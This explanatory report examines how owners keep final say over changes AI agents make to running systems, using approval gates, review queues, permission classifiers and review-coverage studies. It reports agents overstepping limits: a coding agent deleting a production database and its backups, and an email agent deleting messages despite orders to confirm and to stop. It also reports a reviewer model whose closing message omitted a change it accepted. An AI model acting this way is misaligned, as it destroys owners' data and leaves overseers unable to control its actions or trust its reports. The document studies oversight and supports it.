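# The owner as final adjudicator of changes that AI agents make to running systems

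## What it means for an owner to have the last word

AI agents are programs, usually built around a language model, that pursue a task by choosing actions and carrying them out through other software. Many now work on systems in daily use. An online shop, for example, might use one agent to adjust prices through the day as competitors change theirs, another to edit the website's code, and a third to order stock. Automated tests check the agents' work and accept most of it without human review. The owner still has the right to refuse any of it, and in that sense has the last word. How well this protects the shop depends on how many of the agents' bad changes the owner sees, and on what the owner can still do about them by then.

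### Owner, change and gate

The *owner* of a system is the person or body entitled to decide what the system may do, and answerable for it. A *change* is anything an agent does that alters a running system, such as editing code, a setting or a database record, or issuing a payment or purchase order. Edits to the agent's own standing instructions also count, because they affect everything the agent does afterwards. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an operator who left the coding and much of the technical review to agents, but kept control of what entered production (the version of the software that real users depend on) and of which lessons became a lasting part of the project's instructions.

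The *acceptance decision* is the decision to let a proposed change take effect. A *gate* is an automated check that accepts a change, rejects it or sends it to the owner. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026), a design for AI-assisted programming, separates proposing, checking and approving. Agents propose new code together with amendments to the written specification. A program that follows fixed rules and contains no language model checks the amendments against the evidence. A human architect then has to approve only the amendments that affect what other software relies on.

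*Live execution* means that changes take effect on a system in use, so their consequences begin at once. Customers can accept a wrong price in a live shop within seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a much worse case, described by Jeremy Crane, whose company PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses. Crane said that a coding agent deleted the company's production database and its volume-level backups with a single request to the cloud provider, and that the outage lasted 30 hours.

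Amazon's retail site had several serious outages in one week of March 2026. During one of them, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, customers could not check out, open their accounts or see prices for six hours. Internal documents connected a "trend of incidents" with AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputes this, and told Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents it had reviewed was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code. The episode is therefore better evidence of the harm a bad change to a running retail site can do than of the effects of AI agents.

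### Approving, reversing and stopping

An owner can hold the last word in several forms, and they make different demands.

Under *prior approval*, a change waits until the owner approves it. The owner must be available whenever the agents need an answer, and must judge the change from a description before seeing its effects. An absent owner delays harmless and harmful changes alike. Under a *later veto*, the change takes effect and the owner may reverse it afterwards. Work doesn't wait for the owner, but the owner has to notice the problem and needs a *rollback*, a way of restoring the state before the change. This is often easy for a line of code but may be impossible for a stock order that the supplier has already shipped. The same tool can use both arrangements. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes a version of its tool in which the manual modes ask the human beforehand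 and the autonomous modes involve the human only afterwards.

The power to stop everything is cruder than the power to decide on individual changes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by the role they leave to the user. Such scales go back to the ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea work (*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, 2026). An "approver" hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve or needs approval for a consequential action. An "observer" can read the activity logs and has a single control, an emergency switch that shuts off all agent activity. The owner can use this switch without understanding any particular change, but must know that something is wrong and be willing to lose the agents' useful work along with the rest.

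Stopping an agent does not undo the changes it has already made. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls for reviewers who can stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke the agent's access to tools and roll back staged actions. A shop owner who can only stop a pricing agent cannot reverse a bad price it has already set.

### Formal and effective authority

*Formal authority* is the recognised right to decide. *Effective authority* is the ability to make one's decision determine what happens. Economists make a similar distinction between formal and real authority inside firms, and people who call for "meaningful human control" of weapons have the same worry, that humans may be involved in name only.

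An owner can have the right to decide without the means to enforce the decision, as Summer Yue, an AI security researcher at Meta, found in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands on its user's computer, to sort her email, and had told it to confirm before acting. It began rapidly deleting messages. In the post that Willison (2026) reproduces, she wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. The deletions ended when she killed all the processes on that machine, according to the messages quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* relates that she had first tried the agent on a small test inbox, where it did well. She believes that the larger volume of mail set off compaction, a process that condenses an agent's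 running record when it grows too long and can lose an instruction. Nobody disputed her right to decide, but her requirement of prior approval and her orders to stop were both text that the agent might or might not follow, and the only control that worked was physical access to the machine.

The same failure can occur in a system designed with more care. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an approval queue built to hold back decisions that an agent had no permission to make. The system could report that approval existed while an action bypassed the person. It concludes that "a gate that cannot change execution records assent and nothing more." *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls such controls "pseudo-options", as with a stop button that does not work.

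A working control is also not enough to give an owner the last word. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved actions one by one, some relied on automated review by a model, and some wrote rules in advance. The rules written in advance blocked less overreach than either alternative, and a human had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped, even though a refusal would have stopped them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that if people approve actions as a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the company's policy states.

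*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes failures of technical control from failures of institutional control. Technical control means that someone can monitor, constrain or stop the system. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should. Yue lacked technical control until she reached her computer. A shop owner who has a reliable stop button but no time to review the agent's changes lacks institutional control. The paper's definition also requires control to operate "while intervention can still alter the outcome".

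### Wiener's warning

That deadline is an old concern. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that people may understand what a machine is doing only long after it has finished, when their criticism is too late to matter. He accepted the common assumption that machines made by humans must always remain open to human correction in theory, but he found little comfort in it. He was particularly worried about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that we lack the data to intervene before it is complete.

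Speed is only part of this. An owner can also fail to stop a slow process if information about it reaches him too late. Wiener compared the human controller to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because he gets no feedback about his body's position. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner presumably could have halted the line on any day in those six months, but he didn't know he needed to.

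For such cases, Wiener advised making quite sure, before starting the machine, that the purpose put into it is the one we really want. An owner who relies on having the last word is instead relying on correction, which requires both the information and the time that Wiener thought might be missing.

### A chain of four conditions

The owner stops a harmful change only if the change reaches the owner, the owner examines it, recognises the harm, and acts while it is still possible to prevent or undo it. "Harmful" here means that the change leaves the shop worse off than no change would have. Written as a product:

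**chance that a harmful change is stopped = share sent to the owner × share of those examined × share of those recognised × share of those caught in time**

This product is a bookkeeping device for this report and has not been tested as a law, but its factors are familiar from other work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives similar preconditions for human oversight: the relevant information is available, the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly, the overseer is able to act, and a workable intervention exists. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists fewer: usable evidence, time, authority and a means of changing the outcome. Sterz and colleagues add a condition that the product assumes, that the person wants to prevent the harm.

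Suppose, using invented numbers, that the shop's agents make 400 changes a day that pass the automated tests, and that 4 of these are harmful. The gate sends 40 changes to the owner, including 3 of the harmful ones. The owner has 120 minutes a day for this work and a careful review takes 10 minutes, so the owner examines 12 of the 40. Owners in this example recognise 60% of the harmful changes they examine, and catch half of those in time.

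| Condition | Share | Harmful changes remaining, of 4 a day |
|---|---|---|
| The gate sends the change to the owner | 3 of 4 = 0.75 | 3 |
| The owner examines it | 12 of 40 = 0.30 | 0.9 |
| The owner recognises the harm | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| The owner acts in time | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The product is 0.75 × 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.50, or about 7%, although no single step looks disastrous. The owner stops roughly one harmful change every four days, while about 15 others get through. An owner who recognised every harmful change on sight would still stop only about 11%, because most of them are never examined.

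The table rests on two assumptions. The first is that the owner picks the 12 changes without knowing which are harmful, so a queue that put the riskiest first would do better than 0.30. The second is that all 40 changes take effect before the owner reviews them, and those the owner never reaches stay in force. If the shop instead held every change until the owner approved it, a harmful change would do nothing while it waited. But the backlog would grow by 28 changes a day, nearly all of them harmless, and the shop would soon be selling at old prices.

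Multiplying the shares is valid because each is a share of what the previous step left, but improving one can worsen the others. If the owner cuts each review to 5 minutes, the share examined doubles to 60%, but if hurried reading also halves recognition to 30%, the result is still 7%. A gate that sends the owner more changes raises the first share but lowers the second, and may lower the third. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that repeated requests burden the user, and that referring a decision to someone achieves nothing when they lack the context, time or expertise to make it. The product also leaves out *false rejections*, the harmless changes that the owner blocks by mistake, so it is not enough to determine whether reviewing is worthwhile.

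### Why owners keep the last word

Owners still have reason to be involved despite figures like these, partly because they know purposes that the checks do not encode. A test can confirm that a discounted price stays above cost, but it cannot detect that the price breaks the owner's promise not to undercut a supplier this month unless someone has written that promise into the test. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, recommend for this reason that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. The checks can also be wrong. All 4 harmful changes in the shop passed the tests, and the gate let one of them through without a question.

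Owners also bear the consequences. The shop's owner pays for the unsalable stock and answers to the customers, and so has a claim to decide even if the agent has better judgment. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) treats correctness and authority as separate questions: an agent may lack permission to take an action that the evidence favours, and a model's confidence does not give it permission.

A serious objection to giving owners the last word is that they may make worse decisions than the system does. Critics cited by Sterz and colleagues point out that companies often adopt automated systems because they expect better decisions than people make, and then appoint those same people to supervise. Feng and colleagues accept that a user's intervention can make the result worse when the material is too complex for the user to follow. This is a good argument against asking the owner about every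 change, but a weaker one against the right to refuse, because an owner who gives up that right still has to pay for the results.

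## How changes are sorted into those the owner sees and those accepted automatically

Suppose an agent in the shop proposes changing how the checkout applies discounts. The change first goes through deterministic tests, which always give the same result for the same code. If a test fails, the change goes back to the agent and the owner is not notified. If all the tests pass, the gate then determines whether to show the change to the owner.

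Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe one pattern for deciding which actions go to a human. Rules that forbid an action apply first and override everything else. Rules that allow low-risk actions apply next, and the human gets any action that neither set covers. Huang and Zhou suggest sorting actions by how much damage a mistake could do and whether anyone could reverse it. Each rule added to either set leaves fewer changes for the owner to see.

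### Sorting by what a change could break

Hartwig Grabowski's Spec Growth Engine sorts changes by fixed rules. It divides software into parts and gives each one a written specification that lists the part's promises to other parts (its contract), the conditions its tests must check, the parts it depends on and its code. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine*, from October 2026, describes what happens to a change.

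Three checks come first, and a failure in any of them blocks the change. The engine confirms that the specifications are well formed, that the code uses only the parts it declares it depends on, and that every part marked "verified" has recorded, passing tests. It then compares each changed specification with the earlier version and assigns a level:

- HARD changes could break something that others rely on. Examples are rewording a promise that another part uses, deleting a part that others need, and editing the file of rules for the whole project.
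- SOFT changes include adding a component, adding a promise, and changing the conditions that a component's tests must check.
- AUTO changes affect only a part's declared dependencies or its status, which the first three checks already cover.

A change that falls under several levels is assigned the strictest one. If the shop's pricing component guarantees to the checkout that no price falls below cost, rewording that guarantee is a HARD change, while adding a function that gives prices in euros is SOFT.

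The engine cannot determine from a sentence whether a promise has become stricter or weaker, so it treats every rewording of a promise in use as breaking. In one trial, a model shortened a specification from 55 lines to 50 and kept every promised operation, but the engine still classed the result as HARD. This caution takes some of the owner's time but doesn't hide any changes from them.

The SOFT level is riskier. Any change to test conditions is SOFT, even one that weakens the conditions for the discount code, and the engine accepts SOFT changes from agents as soon as the checks pass. If an agent changes the code but not the specification, the engine has nothing to classify, and the tests are then the main protection.

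When a person edits a specification in the engine's graphical interface, the engine compares the new text with the saved file and asks before saving a HARD change. Agents write files directly, so the engine compares their changes with an *accepted state*, a copy of every specification as last accepted. SOFT changes update this copy automatically. A HARD change stays *pending*. The agent can continue to build on it, but neither the changed part nor the parts that rely on a broken promise can become verified until the human accepts the change. If the human rejects it, the change becomes a blocking error, with the human's reason attached, until the agent restores the old text or tries something different.

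A pending change can hurt people if the owner lets unverified code into production. A shop that deploys only verified parts in effect requires prior approval. If it deploys everything that runs, the owner can only veto a change later, and customers may pay wrong prices in the meantime.

The engine also classifies changes using only known dependencies. These don't include a price-comparison website that reads the shop's price feed, so a change to the feed's format could be classified as harmless. The human can therefore declare a part *protected*, which makes every breaking change to it HARD even if nothing inside the project depends on it, but someone has to remember that the website uses the feed for it to be protected.

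### When the engine asks the human

Three switches determine how much of the judging the human leaves to a *reviewer model*, a language model that judges the work without seeing what its author said about it.

The first switch, the draft gate, applies when a person directs the drafting of specifications. At D0 only the human reviews each draft, and at D1 the reviewer model comments first. At D2 the reviewer model may save a SOFT draft on its own if it rates its confidence at 0.6 or higher.

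The second switch, the delegation, lets the reviewer model accept one kind of HARD change, a change that breaks a promise between components. The model can accept it only after the engine finds that every part that relied on the promise has passed its tests again and no longer uses anything the change removed. The delegation never covers protected parts, project-wide rules, new parts or deletions.

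The third switch determines whether an agent may run the project by itself and, if so, whether the reviewer model answers questions in the human's place. The switches and the two ways of starting a project allow eighteen combinations, but only six differ in when the human decides.

| Who directs the work | Setting | What the human decides before it is saved | What the human can review afterwards |
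|---|---|---|---|
| Human | D0 | Every draft | Nothing further |
| Human | D1 | Every draft, with the reviewer model's comments | Nothing further |
| Human | D2 | HARD drafts, and any that the reviewer model rejects or is unsure of | SOFT drafts that the reviewer model saved |
| Agent | Delegation off | Nothing | Open questions and HARD changes |
| Agent | Delegation on | Nothing | The same, plus HARD changes that the reviewer model accepted |
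| Agent | Unsupervised | Nothing | Everything that the reviewer model decided in the human's place |

An ordinary agent run stops when it cannot continue without a decision that only the human may make. In practice this happens early, and three runs ended with two, nine and six items waiting. In unsupervised mode, the reviewer model answers the agent's questions between rounds of work, but leaves a question open if its confidence is below 0.6. It records each answer in the file of project-wide rules. Any change to that file is classed as HARD and falls outside the delegation, so every answer stays pending until the human confirms or overrules it.

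Overruling an answer late means undoing the work the agent built on it. The engine still lets agents write code that depends on open questions, because if they had to wait, the whole run could go only as fast as the owner answered. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* advises owners to settle the large, foreseeable decisions in the goal or the project rules before the run starts.

The published example covers only one program, a number-guessing game. A single language model played every model role, so it reviewed its own work. In the version that a person directed, 43 tests passed and the engine found no errors. The reviewer model then compared the game with its written goal and found three gaps. One was that the goal prohibited network access, but no test checked for it. After two revisions, the reviewer model found no gaps, and there were 47 tests.

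Agents then built the same game twice. The supervised run took 15 minutes and ended with one question for the human. The unsupervised run took 32 minutes, and the reviewer model accepted one HARD change on the human's behalf, which the run's closing message did not mention. The decision was in the project's records, a later check found it, and the developer has since fixed the omission. But an owner who relied on the closing message would have missed the only decision they could have overruled. Nobody planted a harmful change in any of these runs, so they don't show how often the sorting rules or the reviewer model would catch one.

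### Letting a system tighten its own rules

Declaring a part protected is a SOFT change in the Spec Growth Engine, but removing the protection is HARD. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, applies the same asymmetry to a system that revises its own policy, the rules that determine which actions it may take. The system may tighten its policy by itself but can loosen it only through a change that a human reviews and merges. Soni argues that an unattended system "can only converge toward caution" under this rule.

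A fixed procedure that the system cannot modify decides whether a change is tightening or loosening. In Soni's demonstration, the system proposed lowering the risk score at which an action triggers a notification from 0.80 to 0.59. A lower threshold means more notifications, so the procedure classed the change as tightening. It tested the new threshold on recorded attacks and past cases, then adopted it without involving a human. Each proposal must also include a prediction of its effects, and the procedure closes the proposal if the prediction turns out wrong. This works because thresholds have an order that a program can check, with 0.59 stricter than 0.80. Promises written in ordinary language have no such order, so the Spec Growth Engine has to treat every rewording as a possible break.

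The rule stops a system from quietly giving itself more freedom, but it is not enough to keep the owner in control, because a stricter gate can make the owner less effective. In the invented example of the shop, the gate sent the owner 40 changes a day, including 3 of the 4 harmful ones, and the owner had time for 12. Suppose the system tightens the gate until it sends 200 changes a day, including all 4 harmful ones. The owner still examines 12, which is now 6% of the queue instead of 30%, and so examines about 0.24 harmful changes a day instead of 0.9. Soni's procedure offers some protection because it compares the new policy's false alarms with the old one's on recorded cases, but it does not measure how much time the owner has.

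A stricter rule can also cause harm directly. If the pricing agent needs approval to cut any price by more than 5%, it cannot quickly correct a price that an error has tripled.

The rule also applies only to changes in policy. Soni lets the system adopt improvements to its own abilities without human approval if an automated gate confirms a real gain in accuracy and the system can reverse the change in one step. In one test on a small model, accuracy rose from 20% to 70% this way. But a more capable agent can do more under an unchanged policy. For example, a limit of £500 per order allows much more spending once a purchasing agent learns to place a hundred orders a day.

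The sorting depends entirely on the risk score, so a harmful change that scores 0.30 passes under either threshold. Soni checked the safety rules exhaustively, but only on small simplified models of the system, the largest with 291 possible states. These models leave out the component that produces the score. Soni also graded the system himself, which he acknowledges as its fundamental limitation.

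### One final acceptor or several

If a system has more than one owner, the gate must also send each change to the right one. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) classifies organisations by who may accept the *residual risk* of a change, the risk that remains after testing. In a *single-center* organisation, one person or role makes the final decision and can override everyone else. In a *multi-anchor* organisation, at least two roles each make the final decision in their own domain, and the others cannot normally override it. The number of workers or agents does not affect the classification. A founder who goes from one coding agent to twenty still has a single-center organisation if only the founder can give final acceptance. Two engineers who can each refuse changes independently make a multi-anchor organisation.

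Their example is an order system that marks an order "cancelled" both when the customer cancels it and when the payment fails to arrive in time. A change introduces a separate status, "expired", for the late payments. The code is easy to write, but someone must decide what happens if the customer's payment arrives after the order has expired. If different people answer for orders and payments, both have to agree:

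**accepted = eligible AND accepted for orders AND accepted for payments**

A change is *eligible* when it has passed the engineering checks and each affected domain has someone with valid authority to accept the risk. To pass the checks, the change must have a clear purpose, a traceable origin, and sufficient evidence, the agents must have stayed within their permissions, and the release must be ready, including a plan for recovery. A change that affects payments is still eligible while it waits for the owner of payments to answer, but it is not eligible if nobody validly holds that role. Eligibility can also lapse. For example, a change that passed under version 3 of the order rules may need to be checked again under version 4.

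Because different changes need different acceptors, a sorting mistake can send a change to the wrong owner. Suppose the gate classes the new "expired" status as a matter for orders only. The owner of orders examines it carefully and approves it, but the person who would have thought of late payments never hears about it. Having several acceptors doesn't mean that several people check for the same danger, because each answers for a different domain. A single final acceptor avoids this problem, but then the output of all twenty agents must wait for one person. Wang and Liu offer the framework as theory and have not yet tested it on real organisations.

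### Sorting by a model's judgment

Fixed rules are harder to write for an agent that can run almost any command on a computer, because the same command may be routine or disastrous depending on what it affects. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked the user by default to approve every file edit and shell command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Its newer "auto mode" has a language model make many of these decisions.

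Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three groups of actions. Claude Code always allows actions that only read information and actions the user has approved in advance. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them through version control, which keeps the earlier versions. Everything else goes to a *classifier*, a model that judges whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Like the reviewer model in the Spec Growth Engine, the classifier does not see the agent's account of its work, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action.

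The classifier decides most actions in the owner's place. Even most of the actions it blocks never reach the owner. The agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to do the task, and the program stops to ask the owner only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

According to figures published in March 2026, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier works in two stages. The first is deliberately cautious and would by itself block 8.5% of harmless actions and miss only 6.6% of overeager ones. The second reconsiders the actions that the first flagged. It lets more overeager actions through, which Anthropic accepted because it also removes most of the false alarms.

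The 17% is a rough estimate, because it amounts to only about nine of 52 actions and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a much higher miss rate of 81% on deliberately ambiguous requests, partly because the classifier never examines edits that count as routine.

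Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 actions reach the classifier and 5 of them are harmful. At the rates published in March, the classifier would block about 4 harmful actions and 4 harmless ones. It would accept the other 992 or so, including about one harmful action that the owner could find only by searching all of them.

Anthropic has since made auto mode the default, starting with new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026. In October it announced the same default for most Claude apps on those plans, and said it would notify enterprise administrators before changing the default for their accounts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also describes several changes to the classifier. Some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, are now "hard denies", which the classifier should never approve even if the user asks.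 The safety company Apollo Research also attacked the classifier with synthetic cases designed to find weaknesses, and the miss rate on such cases fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Because the cases were synthetic, this result does not show whether the 17% miss rate for real overeager actions has improved.

The same post reports that, among real sessions Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the company's trial comparing the classifier with human approvers, in which the classifier did far better, because a model graded the harm and users were not randomly assigned to the two modes. The two groups may therefore have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review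 high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Who writes the sorting rule

Whoever writes the sorting rule determines which changes reach the owner. For Claude Code, Anthropic supplies the defaults, and users and their organisations can add rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, an "ask" rule takes effect before the classifier and always sends the request to the human, while a "deny" rule blocks an action in every mode. An owner who writes neither depends on the defaults, which can change. Earlier versions let agents upload code without asking to only some branches (parallel versions) of a project. The current default covers every branch except those that appear to be for release, although the classifier still checks the content, according to Anthropic. Soni's rule would not have required the owner's consent to this change, because it restricts what a system does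 to its own policy, not what the vendor does in an update.

Owners also loosen the rules. Anthropic found that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything, though auto mode ignores the broadest ones.

Other owners believe they have written a rule when they have only made a request. Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent to confirm before acting was such a request. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, calls an instruction in a project file a preference and a permission rule a control. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write into Claude Code's instruction files. An automated classification estimated that the built-in controls could cover 16.6% of them, but comparison with human judgments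 suggests the true share is lower. Permission rules do not cover "Never commit secrets", a typical example, because it concerns the content of a file, which they do not inspect.

A harmful change that the rule classifies as minor never reaches the owner. In the shop, the gate sends the owner 3 of the 4 harmful changes, so even an owner with unlimited time and perfect judgment could stop only 75% of them. The fourth might be a small edit to the conditions for testing discounts.

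The owner could instead review changes the gate has already accepted. The Spec Growth Engine makes this easier by listing the specification changes it accepted automatically, with the text before and after. But the shop's gate automatically accepts 360 changes a day, and only one of them is harmful. If the owner spent all 120 minutes reviewing 12 of these chosen at random, they would find a harmful one about once a month. That is far too rarely to protect the shop, but the owner would learn from even one find which kind of change the gate should have sent for review.

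## When changes arrive faster than the owner can review them

The gate in the shop sends the owner 40 changes a day, but the owner has time to review only 12. An organisation can deal with the other 28 in several ways, and it may end up using one of them without anyone having chosen it.

### The owner as a server in a queue

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, calls anyone who handles requests a *server*. Here the server is the owner, and the requests are changes awaiting a decision. The *arrival rate* is the average number of changes that reach the owner per day. The *review rate* is the average number the owner can review per day when there is always another one waiting. *Utilisation* is the arrival rate divided by the review rate. If the owner has 120 minutes a day for reviews and each takes 10 minutes, the review rate is 12 a day, so 9 arrivals a day would mean a utilisation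 of 75%.

The simplest standard model assumes that changes arrive at random, that review times also vary at random (most are short and a few are very long), and that the owner takes changes in order of arrival. As long as the arrival rate is below the review rate, the average delay is:

**time from arrival to decision = 1 / (review rate − arrival rate)**

The answer is in working days and includes the review itself. Multiplying it by the arrival rate gives the average number of changes awaiting a decision.

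| Changes arriving per day | Utilisation | Average time to a decision | Average number awaiting a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | Half a day | 5 |
| 11 | 92% | One day | 11 |
| 11.8 | 98% | Five days | 59 |
| 40 | 333% | No stable average | Grows by 28 a day |

Going from 10 arrivals to 11.8 adds 18% to the owner's work but makes the delay ten times as long, because arrivals are uneven. On a quiet morning the owner has nothing to review and cannot save the idle time for later changes. A busy morning leaves a backlog, which an owner with almost no spare time needs days to clear.

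Real review times probably vary less than the model assumes. If every review took exactly 10 minutes, the average delay at 11 arrivals a day would be a little over half a day instead of a full day, but it would still rise steeply as utilisation approached 100%.

If 40 changes arrive each day and the owner can review 12, the backlog grows by 28 a day. After 30 days, 840 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait 70 days for its turn. Reviewing the riskiest changes first doesn't reduce the number left unreviewed. Reviewing every change at 10 minutes each would take at least four people with the owner's knowledge and authority, each spending two hours a day.

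### Waiting, thinner review and acceptance without review

When changes arrive faster than the owner can review them, either some changes wait, the owner spends less time on each, or some take effect without human review.

If the shop requires prior approval, each change waits until the owner approves it. Waiting is safe if the system can safely run without the change, but a price correction that arrives 70 days late is useless.

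The owner could instead review all 40 changes in 3 minutes each, which uses exactly 120 minutes. Even this is slightly too slow if changes arrive at random, because a queue at 100% utilisation still grows over time. To cut the average delay to half a day, the owner would need to be able to review 42 changes a day, at just under 2.9 minutes each. The owner would also have less time to notice problems and may become less attentive under the load.

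If the shop relies on a later veto, every change the owner doesn't get to stays in force, because silence counts as acceptance. As a result, 28 changes a day go without human review, and nobody has to decide that they should.

### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, July 2026) documents all three outlets at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set developers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared code. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

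The company roughly reached its target after ten months. The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had about doubled. The amount of code to read grew even more, because the median pull request also went from 35 lines to 61.

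| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |

If these percentages and the growth in volume are measured from the same starting point, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two thirds, close to the growth in reviewers, while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. Each reviewer therefore seems to have done about as much detailed reviewing as before, and most of the additional pull requests received either a silent approval or no human review. Consistent with this, the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval may still follow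 a careful review, since a good change may need no comment.

He and colleagues also compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. Late in the study, the company began letting automated review approve some pull requests.

Losing human review did not obviously lower quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-authored work, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature.

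These results make it less likely that human review had been preventing many serious errors, but they are too coarse to show that it was useless. Humans still reviewed about two thirds of the pull requests. The stable merge rate is weak evidence because the company changed who approves merges, and the share of reverts can fall just because the total number of pull requests grows. Reverts also count only the harm that someone noticed and chose to undo in the code. If an agent broke the shop owner's promise to a supplier, these statistics would not show it. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they leave open the possibility of slower damage.

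The study covers a single company, where conditions were unusually favourable because it had many new projects and no spending limit on AI coding tools. Developers chose when to start using AI, and the study compares each developer's output before and after that point. Its 20% figure for slower reviews comes from comparing pull requests by the same author. But the fall in human review coverage and the rise in automated review are company-wide trends without a comparison group, so other changes at the company during those months could have contributed.

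### Review coverage in public projects

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield measured how often pull requests received human review in the public code of 224 organisations with prominent AI projects. In the three quarters up to June 2026, pull requests with no detectable use of AI received a human review about 80% of the time, the same as in early 2024. The rate for those with detectable AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor.

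Human review was much less common for 42 accounts that each had at least 300 pull requests merged in a single quarter. At the lowest point, humans reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' pull requests, down from about 50% in early 2024. Among projects that were active throughout, the rate fell only to about 40%. Bodkin and colleagues selected the accounts by volume, not AI use, so the low review rate is better evidence about overloaded reviewers than about AI-written code.

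Reviewers left fewer comments per line of code almost everywhere. Among pull requests that humans reviewed, comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early 2024 level where AI use was detectable, and to 46% elsewhere. Reviewers may have been paying less attention, but the code may also have been wordier or had fewer small faults.

However, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that human review of agents' work had become more common in public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by agents had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14%, the usual rate for human-written ones. Developers seem to have merged agents' work unchecked at first and later treated it more like a colleague's.

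For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had invoked the agent. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests appear to get either more or less independent review than human ones, depending on whether this developer counts as an independent reviewer or as an author checking their own work. The distinction hardly matters for the shop, because the owner is the person who set the agents to work. Together, the studies suggest that human review becomes thin where the volume of changes has outgrown the number of reviewers, though they do not show that it always declines when agents write the code.

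### The dispute over senior approval at Amazon

An organisation that has lost confidence in its checks may require more human approval. In March 2026, after the outages on Amazon's retail site, the Financial Times reported that Amazon was doing this. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve every AI-assisted change. Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*, traces the plan to an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's technology. These events concerned Amazon's retail business, not its cloud division, where an outage the previous December had involved the coding tool Kiro.

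Amazon publicly denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. The company said the one incident that involved AI began when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A rule about AI-assisted changes would have been hard to apply in this case, because a reviewer who saw only the engineer's change might not have known that AI had played any part in it.

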